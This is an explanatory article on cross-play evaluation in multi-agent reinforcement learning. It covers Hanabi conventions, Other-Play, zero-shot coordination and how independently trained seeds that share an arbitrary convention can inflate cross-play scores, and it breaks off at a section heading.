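# Cross-play evaluation and shared conventions: when independently trained agents agree only because they all learned the same arbitrary strategy

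## Background: testing whether agents can cooperate with strangers

Cross-play evaluation tests whether artificial agents can cooperate with partners they did not train with. It comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Researchers run the same training algorithm several times, pair agents from different runs, and record how well each pair scores when playing together. Each run starts from a different random number, its seed, and researchers also call the run itself a seed.

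The method addresses a weakness of self-play, the usual way to train such agents, in which one learning process controls all the players and improves them together. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. In two-player contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, all optimal strategies are interchangeable, so it hardly matters which one training finds, but it matters a great deal in cooperative tasks. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that must swerve to avoid a collision. They can swerve left or right, provided both do the same. Self-play settles on one direction at random, so robots from separate training runs would crash half the time. Agents built on language models have a related difficulty. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration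 Gap*, gave 32 models a maze to solve and found that most did worse with a copy of themselves than alone.

### The cooperative setting

Researchers usually describe such tasks as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. At each step, every agent observes only part of the game's state and chooses an action. The state and the agents' combined actions determine the probabilities of the next state, and the team receives a single shared reward, so the agents have no conflict of interest. The tasks are difficult because each agent must act well without knowing what its partners have seen or what they will do next.

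An agent's policy assigns a probability to each action the agent could take, given the history of its own observations and actions. A joint policy consists of one policy for each agent, and its expected return, written J, is the total reward the team earns on average. Even when a joint policy has a high return, its individual policies may be useless with other partners, as in the example of the swerving robots.

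### Hanabi and its conventions

Most of the research on this subject uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and sees their partner's hand but not their own.

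The team starts with eight hint tokens and three lives. On each turn a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint, which costs a token. The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the partner's cards that match it.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token if any are missing.
- Play a card. If it is the next one its stack needs, it goes on the stack, and a successful 5 also recovers a token. If not, the team loses the card and a life.

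The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when each player has had one last turn after the deck runs out. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, up to a maximum of 25, though some shuffles make 25 impossible (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*). A team that loses all its lives scores zero, but some researchers let it keep the points it had, so scores under the two rules are not comparable. Bard and colleagues found that the choice of rule makes a considerable difference when the partners are strangers, because strangers misread each other and lose lives.

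A two-player team can give at most 29 hints: the eight it starts with, up to 17 more from discards and four from finished stacks. That is too few to tell the players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play, so good players make each hint mean more than it literally says. Some of these extra meanings are close to common sense. For example, Bard and colleagues observed that complete beginners will play a card they know only in part, because they assume their partner had no other reason to point it out.

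A convention is a regularity in behaviour that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect, where another regularity would have worked as well. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a partner who points out a green card. The rules guarantee that the card is green. If the two players have also agreed to name a card's colour only when the card is playable, the hint also means "play this card", and one hint token conveys what might otherwise take two or three. The pair could instead use colour hints to mean "keep this card" and rank hints to mean "play it". Either agreement works if both players follow it, but a player who follows the first will soon play cards that a partner who follows the second meant them to keep.

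Learning agents invent such conventions without being told to. Bard and colleagues trained agents many times with the same actor-critic algorithm (a standard type of reinforcement learning) and looked at how they used colour hints. One agent gave a colour hint to tell its teammate that the fourth card in the hand was probably safe to discard, while another used the different colours to indicate which card to play.

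### Self-play scores, cross-play scores and the matrix

Two numbers describe how far an agent's success depends on its training partner. Suppose that run A of an algorithm produces a joint policy with one part for the first seat, A₁, and one for the second, A₂, and that run B produces B₁ and B₂. The self-play score of run A is J(A₁, A₂), the average score of agents playing with the partners they trained with. The cross-play score of A and B is the average over both ways of seating them:

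XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ]

Both seatings count because the seats may call for different behaviour. In Hanabi, for instance, one player moves first.

With more than two runs, researchers arrange the scores in a cross-play matrix, where the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the score when run *i* supplies the first player and run *j* the second. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the off-diagonal entries are scores for pairs that never trained together. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) summarise the matrix by its diagonal mean, its off-diagonal mean and the gap between the two. They interpret a large gap as a sign that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their training, and a small gap as a sign that they coordinate as well with unfamiliar partners as with familiar ones. But a small gap can also appear because every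 run happened to adopt the same convention. The off-diagonal entries also reuse the same few runs, so they are not independent, and error bars need to account for this.

A game with a single move makes the arithmetic plain. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, use one in which two agents each choose one of three actions at the same moment and both receive the payoff shown here:

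| | Partner takes action 1 | Partner takes action 2 | Partner takes action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A team can score at most 2 points, either by always taking action 1 together or by always taking action 2 together. Suppose one run learns to take action 1 and another learns to take action 2. Each scores 2 in self-play, but they score −2 in cross-play, a gap of 4. Across many runs, about half the pairs match and half don't, so the average cross-play score is about 0. A pair that always took action 3 would score 1.

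The same thing happens in Hanabi, on a larger scale. Bard and colleagues had every pair of ten of their independently trained actor-critic agents play 1,000 two-player games. Each agent scored 20 or more with itself, but scores fell sharply with other partners, and some agents scored almost nothing with anyone else.

The results that made cross-play a standard test came a year later and concerned the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) had introduced SAD to solve a problem with exploration. An agent in training must sometimes try an action other than the one it rates highest, and a teammate who sees that action may misinterpret it. During training only, SAD therefore shows the teammate both the action the agent took and the one it rated highest. SAD set a new record among learning algorithms for self-play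 in Hanabi.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve SAD agents, three seeds for each of four network architectures, and had every pair play 10,000 games. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In some pairs, the agents' codes contradicted each other. One agent hinted the fifth colour to make its partner discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second.

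These twelve agents differed in architecture as well as seed, so 2.52 does not purely measure what is now called inter-seed cross-play, the average score when the agents come from different seeds of one algorithm and implementation. The figure is also dated. Forkel and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on two-player Hanabi and obtained 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in inter-seed cross-play. When they raised the training setting that rewards an agent for keeping its choices random, the scores became 24.48 and 24.45, which almost eliminated the kind of gap between self-play and cross-play that SAD had shown.

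### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

A low cross-play score shows that two agents cooperated poorly. It counts against the algorithm only if the agents were supposed to be ready for such partners. Researchers have worked on two versions of the problem of cooperating with unfamiliar partners.

Hu and colleagues call their problem setting zero-shot coordination. They imagine several firms building autonomous vehicles that will meet every day in traffic situations nobody foresaw. The firms cannot settle in advance how their cars will behave in each situation, but they can agree on a learning algorithm, and the problem is to find the one they should choose. Treutlein and colleagues describe a test for this. Every party receives the same recommended algorithm, trains a whole team with it and keeps only one agent. These agents then play one game together. The parties have no common labels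 for the actions and observations, so they cannot agree to "always pick number three". The test evaluates the algorithm, using only partners trained with that same algorithm.

Ad hoc teamwork is the older problem of building one agent that can cooperate with teammates it did not choose and did not train with. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues set it as a challenge to the field in 2010, in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. They compare it to a pick-up football match, where a good player joins strangers, works out who is strong and who is weak, and takes whatever role is missing. The teammates may be old programs that nobody can change, and they may not know they are part of a team. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) reduces the problem to three assumptions: the agent cannot coordinate with its teammates beforehand, it has no control over them, and they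 all share a common objective. Stone and colleagues propose evaluating the individual agent by substituting it into teams drawn from a pool of other agents.

The lever game shows how different the two problems can be. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents learn to pull one of the nine, but which one varies between training runs. An agent whose task is to do well among such agents can only guess which of the nine its partner prefers, so according to Treutlein and colleagues it learns to choose among them at random, for an expected score of 0.11. The best policy for zero-shot coordination is to pull the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one that players can identify from a description of the game without labels. Two agents that reason this way score 0.9 every time, but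 either one scores nothing when paired with a self-play agent.

So an agent can be perfect at zero-shot coordination and hopeless as an ad hoc teammate. A critic might pair zero-shot agents with agents trained by a different algorithm and report low scores. A defender can accept the scores but reply that the partners never ran the agreed algorithm, and the critic can answer that partners in the real world won't have run it either. The defender is right about zero-shot coordination, and the critic is right about ad hoc teamwork.

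Researchers distinguish zero-shot coordination from ad hoc teamwork in different ways. Dizdarević and colleagues distinguish them by training algorithm. Partners in zero-shot coordination used the same one, while partners in ad hoc teamwork may have used others. Hu and colleagues add a difference in timing. Work on ad hoc teamwork usually lets an agent learn about its teammates as they play, whereas a zero-shot agent starts the game with a fixed policy and has no time to revise it. Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which every agent receives an identical reward, which makes it harder to excuse a zero-shot agent that fails with partners trained with other algorithms.

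How much the parties may agree on is also debatable. Treutlein and colleagues proposed in 2021 that they should share only the high-level ideas of an algorithm, and no code, parameters or random seeds. Wolski and colleagues take up this stricter reading and write that, ideally, several independent groups would each program the algorithm from its description. They consider running a single program with different seeds a practical substitute.

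### Symmetries and Other-Play

Many of the conventions that make cross-play fail arise from symmetries in the game. A symmetry is a relabelling of states, actions and observations under which the same moves still lead to the same results, with the same probabilities and rewards. In Hanabi, any rearrangement of the colours is a symmetry, such as swapping red and blue on all the cards and in all the hints. Five colours allow 120 rearrangements, including the one that changes nothing. The ranks can't be rearranged this way, because a 1 must be played before a 2.

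A symmetry can also relabel a policy. If a policy discards its first card after a red hint, swapping red and blue turns it into one that discards its first card after a blue hint. The two policies are equally good in self-play, and the rules give no reason to prefer either. A policy that stays the same under every symmetry of the game, and so favours no arbitrary label, is symmetry-equivariant. The SAD agents were far from equivariant because they had given particular colours private meanings, which differed from run to run.

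Hu and colleagues devised Other-Play to remove the reward for such codes. Ordinary self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest J(π₁, π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are the policies in the two seats. Other-Play applies a random symmetry φ to the partner's policy and looks for the joint policy that does best on average over all of them:

J_OP(π) = average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

In practice this takes only a small change to the training program. At the start of every game, each agent receives its own random recolouring, so a card one agent sees as red may look blue to the other. An agent can still point out a playable card, because the hint picks out the same card whatever colour the partner sees. But an agent that hints red to mean "discard your first card" can't predict which colour will reach its partner, so this private code brings no benefit on average and training eliminates it.

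In the three-action game, the only nontrivial symmetry is the swap of actions 1 and 2. Suppose both agents always choose action 1. Half the time the partner's labels stay the same and the pair earns 2. The other half, the swap turns the partner's choice into action 2 and the pair earns −2, so the Other-Play value is 0. Always choosing action 2 also has a value of 0, for the same reason. Two agents that always choose action 3 earn 1 with or without the swap, because it doesn't affect that action.

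No mixture of the actions does better than always picking action 3. If both agents follow one policy that picks action 3 with probability *q*, there are two cases. When neither agent picks it, the random swap makes payoffs of 2 and −2 equally likely, so the average is 0. When at least one does, the pair earns 1 point. The expected payoff is therefore 1 − (1 − *q*)², which is highest when *q* is 1. Agents trained with Other-Play earn 1 point instead of the 2 that self-play would find, but they can also earn that point with a stranger trained in the same way.

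In the Hanabi experiment, adding Other-Play to SAD raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and barely changed the self-play score, which was 23.93. Hu and colleagues got higher cross-play scores with a version of SAD that also learns to predict whether a card is playable. That version scored 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it.

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries before training starts, and it discourages only conventions that break one of them. The worst partner among the SAD agents trained with Other-Play used every colour hint, whatever the colour, to mean "play your fifth card". This code is arbitrary, but Other-Play does not discourage it because recolouring the cards leaves it unchanged. Hu and colleagues argued that Other-Play is the best algorithm the parties could agree on, but their proof assumed that only one policy reaches the highest Other-Play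 value. Treutlein and colleagues showed that several policies can reach that value and do badly with one another, in which case separate runs need a further rule for choosing the same one.

### A cheap proxy

Hu and colleagues presented cross-play as "a cheap proxy" for a method's potential to coordinate with people, rather than as a full test of cooperation with strangers. They reasoned that if separate runs of one method cannot play with each other, they are unlikely to succeed with agents from a different process, let alone with humans. Later in the same paper, they described high cross-play as a necessary condition for playing well with people. This is a good argument for rejecting methods that score low, but it gives much less reason to trust a method that scores high.

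In a trial reported in "'Other-Play' for Zero-Shot Coordination", a self-play agent that had done well in cross-play did poorly with human players. Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent that Hu and Foerster had released. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 points in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed. With the human players it averaged 9.15, even though the scoring rule let players keep their points after losing all three lives, which happened in 85% of those games. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with the same players.

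## How seeds that share one convention produce a high score

The self-play agent that did well with other seeds but badly with people had probably learned habits that the other seeds shared and people did not. The lever game shows how separate training runs can come to share a habit and how this affects the cross-play score.

### The lever game

In the lever game, two players score only if they pull the same lever, and nine levers pay 1.0 while the tenth pays 0.9. Suppose an evaluator trains many seeds of three algorithms, each of which leads to a different rule:

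| Rule | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play | Same rule, but the partner numbers the levers differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle on any 1.0 lever at random | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Take the lowest-numbered 1.0 lever | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Take the only 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Seeds that settle on a 1.0 lever at random match one time in nine, so they average 1/9 in cross-play. Seeds that take the lowest-numbered 1.0 lever always match and get a perfect score. But their success depends on the numbering, which has nothing to do with the game. If a partner follows the same rule but its levers are numbered in a different random order, the two match only one time in nine.

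A programmer can build in the lowest-number rule without meaning to. Suppose a learning program starts by rating every lever at zero, pulls the highest-rated one and breaks ties in favour of the lowest number. If lever 1 is one of the 1.0 levers, both players pull it, earn 1.0 and raise its rating, so they pull it again. The seed affects which other levers the program tries along the way, but rarely changes which lever it settles on.

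The inter-seed test therefore scores the lowest-number rule (1.0) above the 0.9 lever (0.9), although the 0.9 lever is the only one a stranger could work out. In the Other-Play paper, Hu and colleagues note that it is also the only lever that algorithms built to maximise their own team's score would never choose. They trained 30 seeds each of self-play and Other-Play on this game. The self-play agents earned 1.0 in training but failed with partners from other runs, while the Other-Play agents chose the 0.9 lever and earned 0.9 in both settings.

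If all future partners use the same numbering and the same program, the lowest-number rule's perfect score is accurate, and the rule is better than the 0.9 lever. But it is a mistake to treat the score as evidence about other partners. This is the shared-convention problem, in which a cross-play score is high because all the seeds adopted the same arbitrary convention.

### A formula for mixed conventions

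Seeds often agree only in part. A simple model, offered here as an illustration and not as a result from the literature, shows how the score depends on the amount of agreement. Suppose that a share p₁ of an algorithm's seeds adopt convention 1, a share p₂ adopt convention 2, and so on. Two seeds with the same convention score H together, and two seeds with different conventions score L. The chance that two randomly drawn seeds both use convention *k* is p_k × p_k, so the chance that they match at all is

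M = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

The pair scores H with probability M and L otherwise, which gives an expected cross-play score of

XP = H × M + L × (1 − M) = L + (H − L) × M

If the partners come from another population, such as human players or another laboratory's agents, the chance of a match becomes p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …, where q₁, q₂ and so on are the shares in that population. The rest of the formula stays the same.

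If H = 24 and L = 4, and 95% of the seeds adopt convention 1 while 5% adopt convention 2, then M is 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905. The expected cross-play score is 4 + 20 × 0.905 = 22.1, less than two points below self-play. If 10% of the outside partners use convention 1 and 90% use convention 2, the chance of a match with them falls to 0.095 + 0.045 = 0.14, and the expected score falls to 6.8. The outside population would also score well in its own cross-play test, at 20.4.

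The formula also gives the level of agreement an arbitrary convention needs to beat a safe strategy. If the safe strategy scores S with everyone, the convention has the higher cross-play score whenever M is greater than (S − L) / (H − L). In the lever game, more than 90% of pairs must match.

A toy game in *Off-Belief Learning* has a lower threshold. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Hu and colleagues trained ten self-play pairs, and all of them used the bulb. Some used "on" to mean dog and others used it to mean cat, so about half the cross-play pairs earned 10 and the rest lost 10. Removing the barrier would have earned 5 with any partner who looks at the pet. With S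 = 5, H = 10 and L = −10, the threshold for M is 0.75. With two possible codes, M passes 0.75 once about 85% of the seeds use the same one, and the bulb then scores higher in cross-play than removing the barrier.

In real games, conventions may be partly compatible, so the model needs a separate score for each pair of conventions instead of just H and L. The link between shared conventions and high scores still holds well enough for researchers to use it. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a method for training agents with different conventions. The method treats a high score between two agents as a sign that their conventions are similar, and penalises each new agent for scoring well with the earlier agent it is most compatible with.

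### Rank hints in Hanabi

The best-documented case of the shared-convention problem comes from Hanabi. Other-Play's random recolouring discourages codes that depend on particular colours, but the agents still need a way to tell a partner that a card is playable. Nearly all seeds do this by naming the card's rank. For example, if the red 1 and red 2 are on the table and the partner draws the red 3, an Other-Play agent hints "3". The partner assumes the 3 is red and plays it. A hint of "red" could work equally well if the partner took it to mean the next red card.

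Hu and colleagues report this preference as a consistent pattern in their results. Other-Play may encourage it, since the recolouring shuffles the colour names from game to game while the ranks stay the same for both players.

Three partners were prepared to test how agents coped with other conventions. One, Rank Bot, was an Other-Play agent picked at random from five training runs. Another, Color Bot, signalled playable cards by colour. It received extra reward for every colour hint during the first half of training. The extra reward was then removed so that the agent could unlearn any side effects. The part of the input that shows the last action was also hidden, because this made the results more consistent.

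Clone Bot stood in for human players. Hu and colleagues trained it to predict the next action in 240,954 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena. Shuffling the colours at random during training, as in Other-Play, raised Clone Bot's score when paired with itself from 19.93 to 21.01.

Hu and colleagues tested several methods with these partners. Off-Belief Learning (OBL) trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if a given policy had made them. At level 1 that policy is random, and at each later level it is the policy from the previous level. In k-level reasoning, each level learns the best response to the level below. They used five seeds for each method except SAD, for which they reused the twelve agents of varied architecture from the Other-Play experiment. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

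| Method | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| OBL, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| OBL, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| OBL, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
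| OBL, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The Other-Play agents scored 21.77 with each other and 4.05 with Color Bot. Their score of 22.81 with Rank Bot adds little evidence that they can play with different partners, because Rank Bot came from the same set of training runs. They scored 8.55 with Clone Bot, which hints both colours and ranks depending on the situation. Clone Bot plays imperfectly, which may explain some of the lost points. But the level 1 OBL agents scored 13.56 with the same bot, so its mistakes can't explain the whole shortfall.

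An evaluator who looked only at inter-seed cross-play would choose Other-Play (21.77) over level 1 OBL (20.85) and k-level reasoning (17.17). But level 1 OBL and k-level reasoning both beat Other-Play by wide margins when paired with Color Bot and Clone Bot. Inter-seed cross-play can therefore overstate how well methods will do with an outside partner and also rank them in the wrong order.

The OBL agents show a milder version of the same problem. Between levels 2 and 4, their inter-seed score rose from 23.24 to 23.76, while their score with Rank Bot fell from 15.99 to 14.46. Higher levels did better with Color Bot and slightly better with Clone Bot, so the extra training helped with some unfamiliar partners and hurt with others, which the inter-seed scores don't show.

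Training did not always produce the rank convention. In the 2020 Other-Play experiment, one of the twelve runs ended up signalling by colour, and it was the worst partner for the rest. For SAD with Other-Play, Hu and colleagues reported an average cross-play score of 15.32 with all twelve agents and 18.28 without the worst one. Twelve agents make 132 ordered pairs, 22 of which include the worst agent, so those 22 pairs must have averaged about 0.5. The other eleven agents still scored well below their self-play average of about 24 when paired with each other, so the worst agent explains only part of the gap between self-play and cross-play.

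### Games with little to disagree about

In the formula, a cross-play score can be close to H because mismatched pairs lose little or because few pairs are mismatched. If the game has only one good strategy, or if players can do well without a convention, a high score is genuine but is weak evidence about the algorithm. The score could also be high because the algorithm chose its policy for reasons that any party could work out, or because the seeds share an arbitrary bias.

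The cooking game Overcooked provides examples of games that are too easy in this sense. Two cooks in a small kitchen put onions in a pot and deliver soup, earning the team 20 points per delivery. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten seeds by ordinary self-play in each of the game's five standard kitchens and had every pair play 500 episodes. They then trained another ten that started their practice games from a wider range of situations.

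| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, agents trained with ordinary self-play score almost the same in cross-play as in self-play, even though their training does nothing to prepare them for unfamiliar partners. Gessler and colleagues attribute this to the small number of high-scoring strategies in these kitchens. An evaluator who tested a new algorithm only there would get an excellent cross-play score whatever the algorithm did.

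The other three kitchens have large gaps, but these are also weak evidence about conventions. Independently trained cooks move and time their actions a little differently, which puts their partners in situations they have never practised, and some partners stop working altogether. To create the varied starts, Gessler and colleagues recorded games between different agents, then had each agent practise from situations in those recordings with only its own partner. This cut the gap from 61 points to 8 in Forced Coordination and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit. The agents all used the same recordings, so their training was not completely independent. A gap of 71 points also remained in Coordination Ring, which may partly reflect real disagreement about strategy.

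A toy game isolates the effect of unfamiliar situations on cross-play. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights for a cat and an odd-numbered one that lights for a dog. Bob can always identify the pet from the bulb, whichever button Alice presses, so the two don't need a shared convention. Ten self-play pairs still failed in cross-play, because each Bob had learned about only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten Alices. Cross-play scores can therefore be low even when no conventions conflict, and agents that can't handle strangers can still score high.

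Gessler and colleagues redesigned the game so that the cooks must communicate. Each cook now sees only nearby cells, the recipe varies, and in some kitchens only one cook can see which dish to make. Serving the wrong dish loses points. In the simplest kitchen where a cook can also give up points to reveal the recipe to the other, self-play agents scored 154 with their own partners and −55 in cross-play. Varied starts raised the cross-play score only to −17, and Other-Play raised it to 4. In recordings, the self-play agents use private signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter.

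These results suggest checking whether agents can play the game well in more than one way before interpreting a high score. Color Bot and Rank Bot show that this is possible in Hanabi. For a less familiar game, an evaluator could use the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* to search for an agent that scores well with itself and badly with the existing seeds. If the search finds one, the game allows more than one good convention, and the seeds all learned the same one.

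### Grounds that any party could work out

Seeds may agree because the algorithm leads them to a policy that others could find independently. Choosing the 0.9 lever is the simplest example. Another is removing the barrier in the cat-and-dog game, which works because of the rules and needs no agreed signal. In such cases, a high score is evidence that the agents will cooperate with partners who reason the same way.

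Such grounds are sometimes hard to distinguish from an arbitrary rule that everyone happens to follow. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a game of two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and each sees the other's choice after the first round. With no labels on the levers, the players can only choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching to the other lever.

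Repeating and switching are equally good if both players do the same thing. They match in the first round half the time, and after a match they are guaranteed a point in the second. After a miss, they choose at random again. Either policy earns 0.5 points on average, the highest possible value under Other-Play. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they lose a point after every first-round match and average −0.5.

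Treutlein and colleagues solved this with a tie-breaking rule. Each party trains several policies with Other-Play, scores them with a fixed function and keeps the one with the highest score. In their experiments, the function was a neural network with random weights shared by all parties. They proved that Other-Play with suitable tie-breaking is optimal for the formal version of zero-shot coordination, in which the parties agree on an algorithm but share no labels. In the experiments, the rule brought cross-play scores close to the best possible value.

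They considered this success a reason to reject the formal problem. A network with random weights is as unrelated to the game as a lever's number, and a stranger without the network could not predict its choice. They preferred tie-breaking based on natural biases that all parties already have. A preference for simple strategies, for instance, would favour repeating a choice that has just worked. Most people would probably repeat it, but an agent trained separately might not, so whether the preference counts as common ground depends on the partner.

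This disagreement also affects how to judge the rank convention in Hanabi. Someone interested only in partners trained with Other-Play could say that the method succeeded, since nearly all of its seeds can play together. But the rules of Hanabi do not favour rank hints over colour hints, and Other-Play occasionally produces agents that use colour instead. A partner who knows the rules but not the habits of Other-Play agents cannot work out which convention they use.

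### Biases that all the seeds inherit

Changing the seed changes the random numbers used in training, which affect things like the network's initial weights and the actions it tries. Everything else stays the same, and any of it can push all the seeds towards one convention. In the lever game, the program broke ties in favour of lower-numbered actions, so the order of the actions pushed all the seeds towards the same convention.

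Color Bot is direct evidence that temporary rewards can determine a convention. Hu and colleagues rewarded colour hints for only half of the training, yet the finished agent still relied on them. They intended to create this convention, but researchers also add temporary or extra rewards just to speed up learning. In Overcooked, for instance, agents commonly earn points for putting an ingredient in the pot or picking up a plate while a dish is cooking. If such a reward favours one of several equally good ways to share the work, it will push every seed towards that one.

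What an agent observes can also affect how much the seeds agree. Color Bot's training became more consistent when Hu and colleagues hid the last action from it, though this does not prove that the usual input favours a particular convention.

Hu and colleagues report that SAD agents trained with Other-Play cooperated almost perfectly when they had the simplest networks, but that different strategies appeared and cross-play scores dropped as the networks became more complicated. An evaluator who had trained only the simplest network would have seen nearly complete agreement, with no sign that it depended on the architecture.

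Wolski and colleagues trained 176 policies across 22 implementations, and agents from different implementations cooperated as well as agents from the same one. The implementation details they varied therefore did not explain the agreement between seeds. Other details could still explain it, as could biases in the algorithm itself, which a faithful implementation would reproduce.

### A test with driving agents

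Researchers still use a small gap between self-play and cross-play as evidence against reliance on conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) does so for NOMAD, a method that adapts a driving agent to a new city. NOMAD starts with an agent that imitates human drivers in one city, such as Boston, then trains it by self-play on maps of another, such as Singapore, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. With this training, the vehicle reached its goal in over 90% of simulated Singapore trips, up from 42%.

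To check whether the agents had developed private conventions, Wang and colleagues trained five seeds and tested all 25 pairings at several stages of training. They repeated this for three pairs of cities. At every stage, the average cross-play success rate was within about half a percentage point of the self-play rate. They concluded that NOMAD does not depend on "fragile, seed-specific coordination conventions".

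The evidence supports that conclusion, because a convention peculiar to one seed would have lowered the score when different seeds met, if that convention mattered for success. But all five seeds could still share a convention. Wang and colleagues attribute the agreement to the imitation policy and the penalty, which keep every seed close to the same style of driving. This shared bias may be useful, since it comes from human drivers and other road users may share it.

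The test scenes may also have included few situations where a difference in conventions would matter. The median scene began with three vehicles, half of them moving, and the typical distance from a vehicle to its nearest neighbour was 27 metres. In the move from Boston to Singapore, the adapted agents failed on 7.7% of trips, mostly by running out of time, and only 0.7% of trips involved both a failure and a collision. If most trips succeed however the other cars behave, L is close to H in the formula, and the cross-play score will be high whatever conventions the seeds adopt.

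In a second test, Wang and colleagues had one car use the trained policy while all the others followed recorded human trajectories. Its success rate was lower than in self-play but still far better than before adaptation. They suggest that the agents had learned to merge and yield expecting other cars to respond in kind, which would be a convention that all the seeds share. But the recorded cars could not respond, so even a driver with ordinary habits might have done worse among them. To separate the two explanations, the agent would have to be tested with partners that react to it but learned to drive in some other way.

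## Training methods that lead every seed to the same policy

NOMAD's seeds kept similar policies because they all started from the same imitation of human drivers. Two other methods lead seeds to similar policies without human data, and each provably has only one possible outcome under certain conditions. Off-Belief Learning controls how an agent interprets its partner's past moves. High entropy regularisation rewards agents so strongly for choosing at random that private codes can't form. With either method, seeds may agree for reasons that every party has, which is an achievement, or because of an arbitrary choice built into the training, which is an accident.

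### Off-Belief Learning, step by step

An agent that sees its partner light a bulb or give a hint has to infer what the move reveals. In self-play, the answer depends on the partner's policy, which is changing in response to the agent's own, and this feedback produces private codes. Hu and colleagues remove the feedback by fixing in advance the policy that agents use to interpret past moves.

Training starts from a fixed policy π₀, usually one that picks moves at random, and produces a new policy π₁. At each decision the agent does three things:

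1. It works out how likely each possible course of the game so far is, given what it has observed, on the assumption that everyone has followed π₀.
2. For each action, it estimates the average total reward from those situations if everyone follows π₁ from now on.
3. It chooses actions with higher estimates more often.

If *h* is the agent's history of observations and Q(*a* | *h*) is the estimate for action *a*, the new policy is

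π₁(*a* | *h*) = exp(Q(*a* | *h*) / T) / Σ exp(Q(*a′* | *h*) / T)

where the sum runs over all available actions *a′*. The temperature T controls how strongly the agent favours the best action. When T is close to zero, it takes that action almost every time.

When π₀ is random, a partner's move reveals nothing about what the partner has seen. A green hint means only that the card is green. The result is a grounded policy, which uses only the information that the rules guarantee. The agent still expects sensible play in the future, so it has a reason to give its partner useful information.

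The cat-and-dog game shows why both assumptions matter. Alice can use the bulb without a penalty, remove the barrier for a 5-point penalty, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can guess the pet or decline and take 0.5 points. If Bob treats Alice's past move as random, he learns nothing from the bulb and a guess earns 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5. If Alice removes the barrier, he can see the pet and earns 10, which leaves 5 after the penalty. Alice therefore removes the barrier, and in Hu and colleagues' ten runs the agents earned 5 points in both self-play and cross-play.

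K-level reasoning gives a different result because its first level treats the partner's future moves as random too. Alice expects Bob to guess blindly, so she has no reason to show him the pet and takes the 1 point. At higher levels, the agents signaled the pet with bulb codes that conflicted between runs, and never learned to remove the barrier.

### The uniqueness theorem and its conditions

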